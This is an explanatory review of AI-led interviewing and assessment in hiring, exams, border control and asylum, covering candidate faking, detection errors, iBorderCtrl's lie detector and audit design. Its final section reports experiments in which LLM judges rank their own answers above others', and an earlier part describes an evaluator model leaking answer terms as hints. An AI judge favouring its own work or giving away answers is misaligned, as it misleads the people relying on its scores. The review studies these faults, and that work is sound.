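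This is good evidence that the belief drives the shift, but uneven dropout weakens it. In Study 5a, 196 people left the group with the writing task, and no more than 28 left either of the other groups. Study 5b had a similar imbalance. The dropout matters because people willing to write a paragraph may differ from people who aren't.

Knowing more about AI did not noticeably reduce the effect. In Study 2, Goergen and colleagues measured AI literacy, familiarity with AI, personality and several other traits, but only age clearly mattered, and younger people showed a stronger effect. Adding a human to the process reduced the effect somewhat. In Study 6, people who were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision had a median ranking of 19, halfway between the other two groups.

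### Who would be selected only under AI assessment

Goergen and colleagues also estimated how the shift could affect hiring. They imagined an employer who selects everyone who averages above 6 on the analytical statements in Study 3. This employer would select 27% of participants if an AI assessed them but not if a human did.

Part of that 27% is probably ordinary variation, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice. Among participants who had a different assessor in each round, the average was 0.48 points higher for the AI, but the published statistics imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If those changes followed a bell curve, about a third of people described themselves as *less* analytical for the AI. Some people would have landed on different sides of the threshold even with the same assessor twice. The calculation shows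 that a modest average shift can change many decisions near a threshold, but it doesn't predict how many would change in real hiring, in part because it assumes that the employer takes self-descriptions at face value.

### The economics of adapting

Researchers call the general problem strategic classification. An assessor announces or reveals a rule, and the people it applies to change what they show in order to pass. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) traces the model to Hardt and colleagues in 2016, who treated it as a game in which the assessor moves first and the candidate responds. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) writes the response as

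v = argmax [Value(h(v)) − Cost(u, v)],

where u is what the candidate is really like, v is what the candidate shows, and h is the assessor's rule. The candidate picks the v with the best balance between the value of the result and the cost of pretending.

Suppose passing is worth 1 to a candidate, and raising their apparent score takes effort equivalent to 2 per point. Anyone up to 0.5 points below the pass mark will make the effort to reach it. If the pass mark is 5, people with a true score of 4.5 or more pass. An assessor who expects this can raise the mark to 5.5.

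| True score | Pass mark of 5 | Pass mark of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Would cost 1.2, so fails | Would cost 2.2, so fails |
| 4.6 | Pays 0.8 and passes | Would cost 1.8, so fails |
| 5.1 | Passes for nothing | Pays 0.8 and passes |
| 5.6 | Passes for nothing | Passes for nothing |

With the higher mark, the right people pass again, but the candidate with 5.1, who was good enough all along, now has to exaggerate too or fail. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for a measure of what exaggerating costs candidates, and concentrates on groups that face different costs. If exaggerating costs one group 4 per point, a member with a true score of 5.1 would face a cost of 1.6 to pass and so fails, while an equally good candidate with lower costs passes.

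In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026), 17 people described their experience of recorded AI interviews. One non-native speaker of English found it stressful to mask an accent for the system, which native speakers don't have to do.

The standard model assumes that candidates know the rule and calculate correctly. The participants in Goergen and colleagues' studies could only guess the rule, and people who guess wrong go to the trouble of adapting without benefiting from it. An applicant for a counselling job who hides a talent for reading emotions may even lose points. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) adapts the model to people who behave less rationally, which fits these findings better.

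### What follow-up questions give away

A candidate who can tell from the questions what the judge still doubts can exaggerate on that point alone. Suppose a candidate suspects that an answer has missed one of three criteria but doesn't know which. Inventing material for one criterion lowers the candidate's utility by 0.4, so covering all three would lower it by 1.2, which is more than passing would add. If the interviewer then returns to one of the three, the candidate knows which one to invent material for and loses only 0.4.

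Follow-up questions also make bluffing riskier. Suppose passing is worth 1 to a candidate, preparing a false story takes effort worth 0.4, and the story has a 60% chance of surviving each unexpected question. With one such question, the bluffer's expected gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With two, the story survives only 36% of the time, and the bluffer's expected loss is 0.04. An honest candidate who handles each question well 95% of the time still gets through both about 90% of the time.

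Whether a follow-up question does more to reveal the rubric or to expose bluffing depends mainly on what it asks about. "Can you say more about indexes?" reveals that indexes are a criterion, while "What did you try before that, and why did it fail?" reveals little about the rubric but is hard to answer for someone who never did the work. The simulated students who bluffed in the Illinois exam all failed, but they followed fixed instructions and could not learn from one attempt to the next.

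A system with fixed questions gives candidates no clues during the interview, but it rewards rehearsal. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees planned calm expressions and keywords, explaining, "Can't risk surprises with a system that can't ask follow-ups." Nine of the 17 interviewees described deliberately using keywords or similar tactics. In Reddit discussions the researchers also read, some people said they exaggerated their smiles and eye contact in case the system was scoring them. People who post interview tips are probably more strategic than most, so the posts are evidence of the tactics candidates try but not of how common those tactics are.

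Résumés are even easier to embellish, because candidates face no follow-up questions as they write them. Candidates in the micro1 experiments by Aka and colleagues listed an average of 23 skills, and the AI interview for the junior developer job tested three of them. A candidate can't know how deeply the interview will go into any one skill, so a false claim is riskier there than on a résumé.

### Applicants who withdraw

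Applicants can also respond to an assessor by withdrawing. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment led from Monash University in Australia, describes this choice with a similar formula. Applicants continue if the probability of success times the value of the job, minus the costs of the interview, is at least as good as their other options.

The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and randomly divided the 3,296 applicants into groups. A control group only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Another group was invited to a live Zoom interview. The rest were invited to a recorded interview with no interviewer present, in which they answered five fixed questions for up to two minutes each. Their invitation said whether an AI or the hiring team would assess the recording.

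| | Invited | Continued | Continued, top quarter by résumé score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (click a link) | 667 | 85% | 89% |
| Live interview | 94 | 68% | 70% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% | 40% |

In the experiment that Aka and colleagues cite on AI-assessed interviews, most of the drop in completion came from the interview format, not the AI. Among people invited to a recorded interview, completion was only three percentage points lower when an AI would do the assessing, and chance could explain that gap. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by about six points.

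The lack of follow-ups doesn't explain the gap between live and recorded interviews either, because the live interviewer read out the same questions and was told not to depart from them. Avery and colleagues looked for other reasons by showing 606 people with suitable skills one of the two invitations. Those who saw the recorded format expected more competition, guessing that 35% of applicants had received an invitation, compared with 21% for the live one. They also rated it less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. People who expected more competition or rated the format less fair tended to say they were less willing to complete the interview.

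Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but equally likely to continue in the control group. An employer that compares only the scores of people who finish would miss this difference, as it would miss the dropouts at micro1.

Both an AI and professional recruiters scored the answers of the people who finished. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, while the AI's correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. The recruiters' first impressions may have influenced their later scores, but they also saw or heard the candidates, while the AI read only transcripts. A year later, candidates with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores therefore had some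 predictive value despite anything candidates did to please it, but they explained only about 2% of the variation in who had found a new job or role, so they were a weak guide to any one person.

### Answers written by another AI

A candidate in a remote interview can now have an LLM write the answers. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) describes browser extensions that read exam questions from the screen and produce answers within seconds. In the Reddit discussions that Sakib and colleagues analysed, some applicants had used LLMs to write polished interview answers, and some had used AI voices to deliver them.

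Employers are worried about this, but they have far better figures on suspicion than on cheating. Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) reports an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment. The misconduct includes unauthorised AI use but isn't limited to it.

In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% of respondents involved in hiring were very or extremely confident that they could distinguish AI-assisted work from a candidate's own skill in an interview, while 36% were slightly or not at all confident. These percentages would fit a group of only 11 people, so the exact shares mean little. One respondent had a hunch that material was AI-generated but found it "hard to prove".

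Hunches can also be wrong. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) cites a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. That figure doesn't measure how many candidates were turned away this way. But it fits the signs of AI that a recruiter described to Tech Times UK, such as delays, filler phrases and unnatural language. A candidate who is nervous or translating in their head can show all of these signs.

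Even a fairly accurate detector would flag many honest people. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates use hidden help, and the detector flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 160 candidates who used help and 80 who didn't, so a third of those flagged would be honest. An interviewer that responds to a flag with harsher questions could then make the honest candidates sound guilty, as the interrogators did in the experiment by Kassin and colleagues.

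Follow-up questions are the remedy employers mention most. Respondents in *Four Years of GenAI* said that a live explanation of one's work is hard to fake, even with AI help. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) argues that follow-ups about the candidate's own decisions show who did the thinking more clearly than a series of questions with standard answers. Both are reasonable opinions, but neither is a test of how well candidates with a current LLM would handle follow-up questions.

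Candidates can secretly use an LLM to answer follow-up questions too, which can undo the deterrent. If this help raises a bluffer's chance of surviving each question from 60% to 90%, bluffing is still worthwhile with two questions (0.81 − 0.4 = 0.41). Deterring it would take nine, but an honest candidate who handles each question 95% of the time has only a 63% chance of getting through all nine. Asking more questions is therefore a poor defense against AI assistance. The interviewer needs questions that are harder for the LLM than for an honest candidate, such as one about a detail the candidate has just drawn on a shared screen.

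A judge can also look for patterns in the whole record. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use shows up in a person's behaviour across a full set of answers as well as in single ones. This favours checking for AI use by rereading the full transcript rather than turn by turn. In the Illinois exam, the AI judge that noticed a student's sudden change of style was reading the whole transcript. But survey answers are typed, and LLM answers read aloud may leave different traces.

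In response, more than half of the employers in a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers had added an extra human interview, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). The survey was run by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. Employers can also allow AI openly where the job allows it, and judge how candidates check, correct and explain its output, as *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* suggests. Honest candidates then no longer compete against people who use AI secretly.

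### Whether to tell candidates the criteria

Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require organisations to be open about AI assessment. Goergen and colleagues' results suggest that telling candidates only that "an AI will assess you" can distort their answers, because they guess how it will judge them. Several people told Sakib and colleagues that they wanted a simple explanation of what counted, such as whether the system scored facial expressions, and one worried about looking away to think.

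The best argument for saying more comes from an experiment by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and colleagues, published as *From Opacity to Transparency*. Melancon (2026) describes it in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* Online job seekers recorded answers to standard questions, and those who expected an AI to rate them admitted to considerably more exaggeration than those who expected a human. An analysis of the videos found the same difference. The AI scored exaggerators as highly as people who described the same qualifications honestly, while human raters generally gave exaggerators lower scores.

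Another group was told that the AI would use facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords to assess teamwork, job-related ability, work style and personality. These people were as authentic as those who expected a human. Lakhiwal's explanation is that applicants who don't know the criteria try everything they can think of.

*Do job candidates fake to AI* (2025) also found that an AI interviewer makes people more inclined to fake, and linked this to how well they think an AI can detect faking. But Goergen and colleagues cite work by Suen and Hung in which faking went up or down depending on the design of the AI interface. How an AI judge affects honesty probably depends on what candidates can see of it.

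The argument against disclosure is that bluffers can use the criteria too. Lakhiwal and colleagues acknowledge that transparency may encourage opportunism, and one of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees said that anyone can game an AI interview after working out how it scores. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it disclosed categories but not answers, and knowing that the system counts keywords is of limited use without the list of keywords.

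How much a bluffer gains from disclosure depends on the criterion. If candidates learn that they will have to explain a decision they made and what they would now do differently, the honest ones can prepare an example, but a bluffer still has to invent one and defend it. If they learn that the word "stakeholder" earns a point, everyone will say it and the point will mean nothing. If a criterion stops working once candidates know about it, it was measuring inside knowledge, which candidates with coaches or several earlier attempts are most likely to have. That is a reason to replace the criterion rather than keep it secret.

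The same reasoning applies to software designed to detect exaggeration directly. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) describes a model that uses facial expressions and head movements to estimate how much candidates manage the impression they make. The paper says employers must inform applicants beforehand. Applicants who know may well hold their heads still, and those who can't easily control their movements would be at a disadvantage.

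Telling candidates the criteria is safer than telling them during the interview how they are being rated. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, showed people algorithmic scores that were badly wrong, and their behaviour moved towards the scores. A candidate who learns halfway through an interview that the system has rated them poorly may start to perform worse, whether they see a score or infer the rating from a third question on the same topic.

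## Border and asylum interviews: scoring honesty and consistency

A person who senses an interviewer's doubts may answer differently. iBorderCtrl, a research project that the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019, planned to make such doubts visible. An animated border guard would question travellers from outside the EU, software would score their honesty after each answer, and the guard's manner would change with the score. Asylum officials often rely instead on discrepancies between a person's accounts as a sign of dishonesty. Questioning can cause honest people to receive low honesty scores or give inconsistent accounts.

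### From a webcam interview to a border guard

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) and the project's final summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, describe these steps:

1. Before the trip, the traveller uploads a picture of their passport and answers the animated guard's questions aloud in front of a webcam.
2. Software scores the answers for signs of deception, and the traveller receives a QR code.
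3. At the border, a human guard scans the code, takes fingerprints and compares the traveller's face with the passport.
4. A risk assessment tool combines the results of all the checks. The guard sees a score on a tablet and decides what to do.

A human makes the decision but mostly sees the software's conclusion, like the recruiters on micro1 who rarely opened the interview recording. Travellers usually did not see their results, so they could not dispute them.

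Questioning and judging were more closely linked in the online interview. Its developers write in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) that the final version would adapt the animated guard's attitude, question by question, to the level of deception detected. The guard would respond to apparent lies in a sceptical tone, according to Business Traveller's *Lie detector tests could become part of airport security* (2018).

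The developers hoped that such cues would draw richer responses from travellers. But they also list stress and anxiety among the mental states that drive a liar's behaviour, and a sceptical official can cause both in an honest person. One false alarm could therefore make the next more likely. Similarly, in the experiment by Kassin and colleagues, interrogators who expected guilt made suspects sound more defensive.

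### How the software scored a face

The lie detector, called Silent Talker, ignored what people said. It tracked 38 features, such as blinks of the left eye, reddening of the face and movements of the head. For each second of video, a neural network turned them into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer was the average

D = (d_1 + … + d_n) / n,

where each d is the score for one second and n is the number of seconds in which the software could find the face and both eyes. An answer counted as truthful at −0.05 or below, as deceptive at +0.05 or above, and as unknown in between. If a four-second answer scored −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the average would be 0.1, and the software would call the answer deceptive.

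### An accuracy test with 32 people

To train and test the network, O'Shea and colleagues recorded 32 volunteers, 15 truthful and 17 deceptive. The truthful volunteers packed a suitcase with holiday items and answered 13 questions about themselves and what they had packed. The deceptive volunteers had a false identity and an invented relative, and an assistant hid a prohibited item in their luggage, such as soap powder standing in for drugs.

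The animated guard was a still picture with a neutral expression, and a hidden researcher clicked to start each question. The test therefore can't show how a guard that reacts to suspected lies would affect honest travellers.

When the network was trained on other moments from the same people's interviews, it classified about 97% of the video correctly. The developers also ran nine tests on people who weren't in the training data, each with one truthful and one deceptive person. Average accuracy fell to 76% for the truthful people and 74% for the deceptive ones, and individual results ranged from 10% to 100%. With only nine results, the true average for deceptive people could plausibly be anywhere from about 50%, no better than a coin toss, to nearly 100%.

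Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, argue that the network had probably adapted too closely to the few people it was trained on. They also point out that one of its 38 inputs was the person's gender. The published results for the 18 unseen people suggest why that matters:

| Unseen people | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful men | 8 | 80% |
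| Truthful women | 1 | 38% |
| Deceptive men | 4 | 57% |
| Deceptive women | 5 | 87% |

The network did better with truthful men and deceptive women than with deceptive men and the one truthful woman. A rule that called every man truthful and every woman deceptive would have been right for 13 of the 18, or 72%, close to the network's 75%. The test can't rule out that the network relied on gender, but the groups are too small to prove that it did. O'Shea and colleagues warned that the imbalance in gender and ethnicity might have affected the results.

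### What the scores would mean at a border

A reporter for The Intercept took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software judged four answers false and scored her 48 out of 100. The Hungarian officer said the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She got her results only by filing a request under European privacy law.

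Her result roughly matches what the developers' own figures imply. If the software misjudges 24% of honest answers, an honest traveller would get an average of about four false alarms in 16 questions. If the errors are independent, only about 1% of honest travellers would get through all 16 without one.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculated what would happen if the software flagged whole travellers at these rates. If 50 of 1,000 travellers lied, the software would flag 37 of those 50 and 232 of the 950 honest travellers, so only 14% of the people it flagged would be lying. If one traveller in 1,000 lied, that share would be 0.3%. About a quarter of all travellers would have to lie for half the flags to be correct.

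A flag was only supposed to lead a border guard to look more closely, so even many false alarms might do no more than delay travellers, provided the guard judged independently of the score. Minkin and Brandner warn in *Borderline decisions?* (2024) that automated results can seem authoritative and mislead users. They argue that the software is only worth having if it beats trained humans, and cite an experiment in which trained parole officers detected lies with 77% accuracy. But the officers and the software judged different people telling different lies, so a fair comparison would have border guards judge the same recordings as the software.

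### The developers' answer and the dispute over documents

Many psychologists reject the idea that small facial movements reveal lies. Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation at the University of Derby, told The Intercept that the project was "not credible" for this reason. O'Shea and colleagues accept that no single movement reveals a lie. They argue that the network learns combinations of many movements from examples, so it doesn't depend on a particular psychological theory being right.

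Minkin and Brandner partly agree, since a disputed theory would matter less if the software were accurate enough. That argument depends on the accuracy test, which the developers described as a first stage that needed more people. The final summary reports "very interesting and promising results" from the later pilots but gives no error rates. In 2024, Minkin and Brandner noted that the test results from Hungary, Latvia and Greece were still not public.

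The project's website acknowledged that the lie detector would affect travellers' fundamental rights. It said that the test was voluntary at the time and that discrimination "therefore cannot occur". This defence is weak because software can misjudge a volunteer as easily as anyone else.

Official accounts of the pilots are also hard to reconcile. In *Parliamentary question* (2020), the European Commission said that, according to the project, only project staff had taken part in the trials, and that nobody had planned to pilot a working system. But the final summary describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries, and The Intercept's reporter did not work for the project.

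Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, tried to obtain the documents. The EU's research agency refused most of his request in January 2019, and he sued. De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains the two rulings:

- **December 2021:** The EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal. The agency had not fully examined the request for documents about the project's authorisation, and had released too little about how the project was carried out.
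- **September 2023:** The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal for fuller access. It did criticise part of the lower court's reasoning, because a project's duty to respect fundamental rights doesn't show that it has respected them.

According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the agency released many documents after the first ruling, but information on false positives and the risk of discrimination stayed secret to protect commercial interests. Breyer also says the Commission had to admit that the project never evaluated what share of people the software labelled as possible liars, or whether it made more errors with some groups. He is the claimant and a committed opponent of the technology, but if he is right, the secret documents may not contain better accuracy figures than the published ones.

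The project ended in August 2019, and Minkin and Brandner found no public information on whether anyone would use the system. Breyer says the EU then funded a follow-up project, TRESSPASS, which also tested ways to assess travellers' sincerity. He considered further use of iBorderCtrl's technology at EU borders unlikely, but warned that companies might use it to screen job applicants (Bacchi, 2021, *High-tech lie detector used at Europe borders face scrutiny*). *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, a later paper, applies facial analysis to job interviews and describes iBorderCtrl as the first known attempt to detect travellers' lies with a neural network and computer vision.

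### Why honest accounts change

An asylum applicant may describe the same events to a border officer, an asylum interviewer and a judge, months or years apart. *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on asylum decisions, cites a 2005 study of Swedish migration officials. In that study, the officials' most common rule of thumb for judging whether someone was truthful was to look for contradictions between accounts.

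Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) tested whether honest people's accounts stay the same. They interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice about one traumatic and one non-traumatic event, asking the same specific questions each time. The refugees had come to Britain under a government programme without having to go through the asylum process, so they had no reason to lie.

All 39 people changed some of their answers between interviews. They changed peripheral details more often than central facts, especially when describing the traumatic event. People with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress gave more discrepant answers when the gap between interviews was longer. An official who distrusts discrepancies may therefore be most likely to disbelieve the most traumatised applicants, particularly if the asylum process is slow. The experiment had no group of liars, so it can't show whether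 liars contradict themselves more or less often than these people did.

Soldiers' memories vary too. ISTSS, a professional society for the study of traumatic stress, describes a 1997 study in which 59 Gulf War veterans reported, one month and again two years after returning home, which of 19 experiences they had had. Fifty-two changed at least one answer. They most often changed their answer about extreme threat to their personal safety, and as many switched from yes to no as from no to yes. If answers changed independently, a change rate of about 11% per item would be enough for 52 of the 59 to change at least one, so even someone with a fairly stable memory will usually give an inconsistent answer somewhere in a long list.

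Details can also appear late because they are hard to talk about. *Refugee blues*, a review of refugees' mental health, cites research in which people with a history of sexual violence found it harder to disclose personal information in British asylum interviews. If such a person mentions an assault only in a later interview, a system that compares transcripts could mark it as a discrepancy.

UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, tells officials to investigate discrepancies. Its *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* says that the applicant and the examiner share the duty of establishing the facts, that a further interview may be necessary to clarify apparent inconsistencies, and that untrue statements are not in themselves a reason to refuse someone. UNHCR's *Beyond Proof* (2013) treats consistency as one indicator of credibility, along with others such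 as detail and plausibility. A system that subtracts points for each discrepancy without asking the applicant about it would not follow this guidance.

### How asking again can produce the evidence

Suppose an AI interviewer asks an applicant about the same details twice and marks the applicant as doubtful if any answer changes. Honest people change each detail 10% of the time and liars 15% of the time, and half of all applicants are lying. These figures are invented, but they show what happens when the system asks about more details:

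| Details asked twice | Honest people with a discrepancy | Liars with a discrepancy | Share of people with a discrepancy who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% | 55% |
| 30 | 96% | 99% | 51% |

With 30 repeated details, the system finds a discrepancy in almost everyone's answers, so finding one is almost no evidence about honesty. The number of discrepancies is weak evidence, because honest people average 3 and liars 4.5. But a judge can use that difference only after measuring how often honest people with similar levels of trauma change their answers over a similar period.

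The running assessment can make this worse. If the system repeats questions only to people it already doubts, only they get the chance to contradict themselves, as with the doubted candidate's slips in the earlier example. The wording of its questions can also create a discrepancy. If it first asks when the soldiers came and later asks when they came to the house, an applicant may truthfully give two different dates. And if the first interview included a leading question, the applicant's memory may have changed before the second, as it did for the witnesses to the robbery.

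Scoring applicants on consistency can also discourage them from correcting honest mistakes. Suppose an applicant says in her first interview that soldiers came in March, and later remembers that they came in May. If she corrects herself, the system records a discrepancy. She can avoid this by repeating the mistake, but if a document later shows that the soldiers came in May, she will seem to have lied twice. An applicant who invented a story and memorised it does not face this choice, and can get full marks for consistency.

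The pressure also makes the second interview less useful as a check. If people repeat their earlier answers instead of trying to remember the event, the two accounts will agree whether or not the first was accurate. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, a study of eyewitness memory, cites research that found no strong relationship between consistency and accuracy. The study suggests that keeping the same interviewer should reduce the social pressure to be consistent and encourage witnesses to add new information. An AI could easily conduct both interviews, but the benefit would probably disappear if people knew it was comparing their answers.

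Asking again can help honest applicants if the interviewer treats changes in their answers as possible improvements. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* analyses reports by clinicians who examined applicants. One 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo described events as if they had happened within a few months, but her written statement spread them over several years. The clinicians found that frequent repetition and redirection sometimes helped people piece together a more complete account. An AI interviewer could use the same technique, but it would have to point out any discrepancy, ask the applicant to explain it, and record both the discrepancy and the explanation before anyone scored the answers.

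### When a contradiction is good evidence

Contradictions can expose lies. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had 82 Swedish police trainees each question a mock suspect about a theft. Half of the trainees had learned to let the suspect give a free account, then ask indirectly about the evidence before revealing it. Guilty suspects who didn't know what evidence the interviewer had often contradicted it. The trainees who had learned this technique judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others.

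This also supports having the questioner know what the judge needs, because the method works only if the interviewer chooses questions with the evidence in mind. But the contradictions in this experiment were between a statement and independent evidence about a central fact, within hours of the event, rather than between two memories of the same event months apart. The suspects were also students or other volunteers with no history of persecution to recount.

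Independent evidence is often scarce in asylum cases, so officials have more reason to compare an applicant's statements with one another. How much a contradiction shows depends on what changed. An applicant who gives a different year for an arrest may have misremembered it, but misremembering is a less likely explanation if they first describe a long imprisonment and later say they were never arrested. Evans Cameron notes in *Refugee status determination and the limits of memory* that gaps and changes are normal in memory and typically become larger when psychologically vulnerable people recall upsetting events under stress. A changed detail is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty, though some contradictions may still indicate it.

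### AI in asylum offices in 2026

No authority is publicly known to have used AI in 2025 or 2026 both to question and to assess asylum or visa applicants. This is only weak evidence that none does, especially outside Britain, since the best-documented current tools are in Britain. Even there, *New report*, an October 2026 press release from the campaign group Open Rights Group, describes "near total secrecy" about AI in the immigration system.

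The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses one AI tool to search policy information and another to summarise asylum interviews from finished transcripts. The summarising tool does not ask questions or formally score the answers. A Home Office spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) said that trained caseworkers make the decisions.

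A summary can still affect how credible someone seems. If an applicant says "I think it was in March" and the summary says "in March", a later answer of "May" looks like a contradiction instead of a correction. If the summary leaves out the interviewer's confusing question, the decision-maker can't tell why the answer was confused.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how many of the failures could have changed a decision. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026.

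Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI wrote it. Showing them the summary before the caseworker decides would let them point out where it left out an "I think".

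## What the cases have in common, and how to design and audit such a system

An asylum applicant who never sees the summary of their interview depends on someone else to notice what it leaves out. Researchers, teachers, auditors or hiring managers provided some outside check on all the automated systems in the earlier sections, but they could only find problems in what they were able to see.

| System | Who asks | Who judges | What the judge sees | Outside check | What the check could detect |
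|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery chatbot | GPT-4, with 25 set questions | GPT-4, after every answer | The answers, with instructions to approve false details | A memory test about a video the researchers knew | False memories that the conversation created |
| Illinois exam | An interviewer without the rubric | A hidden evaluator, turn by turn | The conversation, the rubric and its own earlier marks | Second reads by two LLMs; two people who graded ten attempts | Credit for prompted answers |
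| NYU exam | A voice AI | Three LLMs, which then read one another's scores | The transcript and the rubric | The instructors' own grading of 36 exams | Grades that differ from a person's for the same exam |
| Philippine hiring | A voice AI | A recruiter | The transcript, the recording and test results | Employment records after a month | Whether AI-led interviews led to more lasting hires |
| micro1 | An AI | The AI, then a recruiter | AI: transcript and code. Recruiter: mostly the AI's report | An expert who reviewed 60 recordings; a final interview by a manager who had not seen the report | Expert: ratings that the answers don't support. Manager: ratings that don't hold up in a new conversation |
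| Eightfold | An AI | The AI, then the employer | The answers and the scoring criteria | A bias audit of the final scores | Gaps between demographic groups |
| iBorderCtrl | An animated border guard | Face-reading software, then a human guard | Software: the face. Guard: a risk score | A test with 32 volunteers whose honesty the researchers knew | Wrong verdicts on people facing a guard that did not react |

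### Most of the checks tested only the judging

Many of these checks started from a finished conversation. The second readers in Illinois, the instructors at NYU and micro1's expert had the same questions and answers as the first judge, so they could find a mark that the answers didn't justify. But they couldn't tell whether a student would have answered a clearer question well, because that answer wasn't in any transcript.

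To learn about the questioning, a checker needed information from outside the conversation, such as the robbery video or the Philippine employment records. Such information is slow or expensive to get, and it is incomplete, since nobody learned how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

In Illinois, at Eightfold and in the plans for iBorderCtrl, the system's assessment of one answer helped determine what came next. No one checking these systems deliberately changed that assessment to see how the rest of the conversation would change, the way Kassin and colleagues did with human interrogators.

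### Questions that everyone gets first

An easy way to keep the system's running assessment of a person from influencing the most important questions is to ask those questions first. The system asks everyone the same core questions in the same words, then gives one general invitation to say more, and only then starts adaptive probing. The developer can check the core questions in advance for any that assume their own answer. Everyone also gets the chance to talk about each core topic, even after a weak start.

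A fixed core also lets auditors compare candidates' scores before and after the follow-ups. Suppose two candidates each earn 6 out of 10 on their core answers. The interviewer then asks the first candidate six follow-ups and the second candidate one, and their final scores are 8 and 6. The first candidate may have known more, but the entire two-point gap appeared in the follow-ups, where the system treated the candidates differently, so an auditor should read those first.

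Candidates can share fixed questions and rehearse their answers. A developer can slow this sharing and rehearsal by writing several versions of each question, provided a trial shows that they are equally hard. Fixed questions also leave less time for follow-ups. This matters most in short interviews with one well-defined aim, where adaptive questions have worked best.

### How much to tell the interviewer

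An interviewer without the rubric can't read out the answer key, but it can still give hints. In the Illinois exam, hints reached a simulated student because the evaluator put terms from the reference answers into its guidance. Challen and Zilles had told the interviewer to prefer open prompts to questions that break the answer into parts, but this did not prevent the hints.

Their system saves the evaluator's guidance to the interviewer at every turn. Any system with two models should do the same, because a transcript doesn't show which model a hint came from. If a term that gives away the answer first appears in the guidance, the developer has to restrict what the evaluator can send. If it first appears in the question, the interviewer probably added it from its own training, and the developer has to check questions before the student sees them.

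Withholding the rubric has a drawback, because interviewers that could read it asked more informative questions in the trial by Stuart and colleagues. One compromise is to give the interviewer the topic but not the answer. For example, it could be told to "find out how the student would compare two versions of a product", with no mention of A/B tests or controls. This makes hints less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a capable model will often guess the answer anyway.

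### A second read by a different model

The Illinois second reads were stricter about prompted answers than the live evaluator. It is less clear whether the second read needs a different model. The usual argument for using one is that LLM judges favour their own work, and two experiments from 2026 measured this bias.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight LLMs answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written which. A model might rank its own answer first simply because it is the best, so the researchers compared different judges' ranks for the same answer:

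bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer)

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the model behind each answer reduced the average bias by only about 0.09 places, so hiding the names offers little protection.

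The same eight models also played doctors in 200 consultations with a simulated patient and then ranked the conversations. Here the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of each conversation the judges saw.

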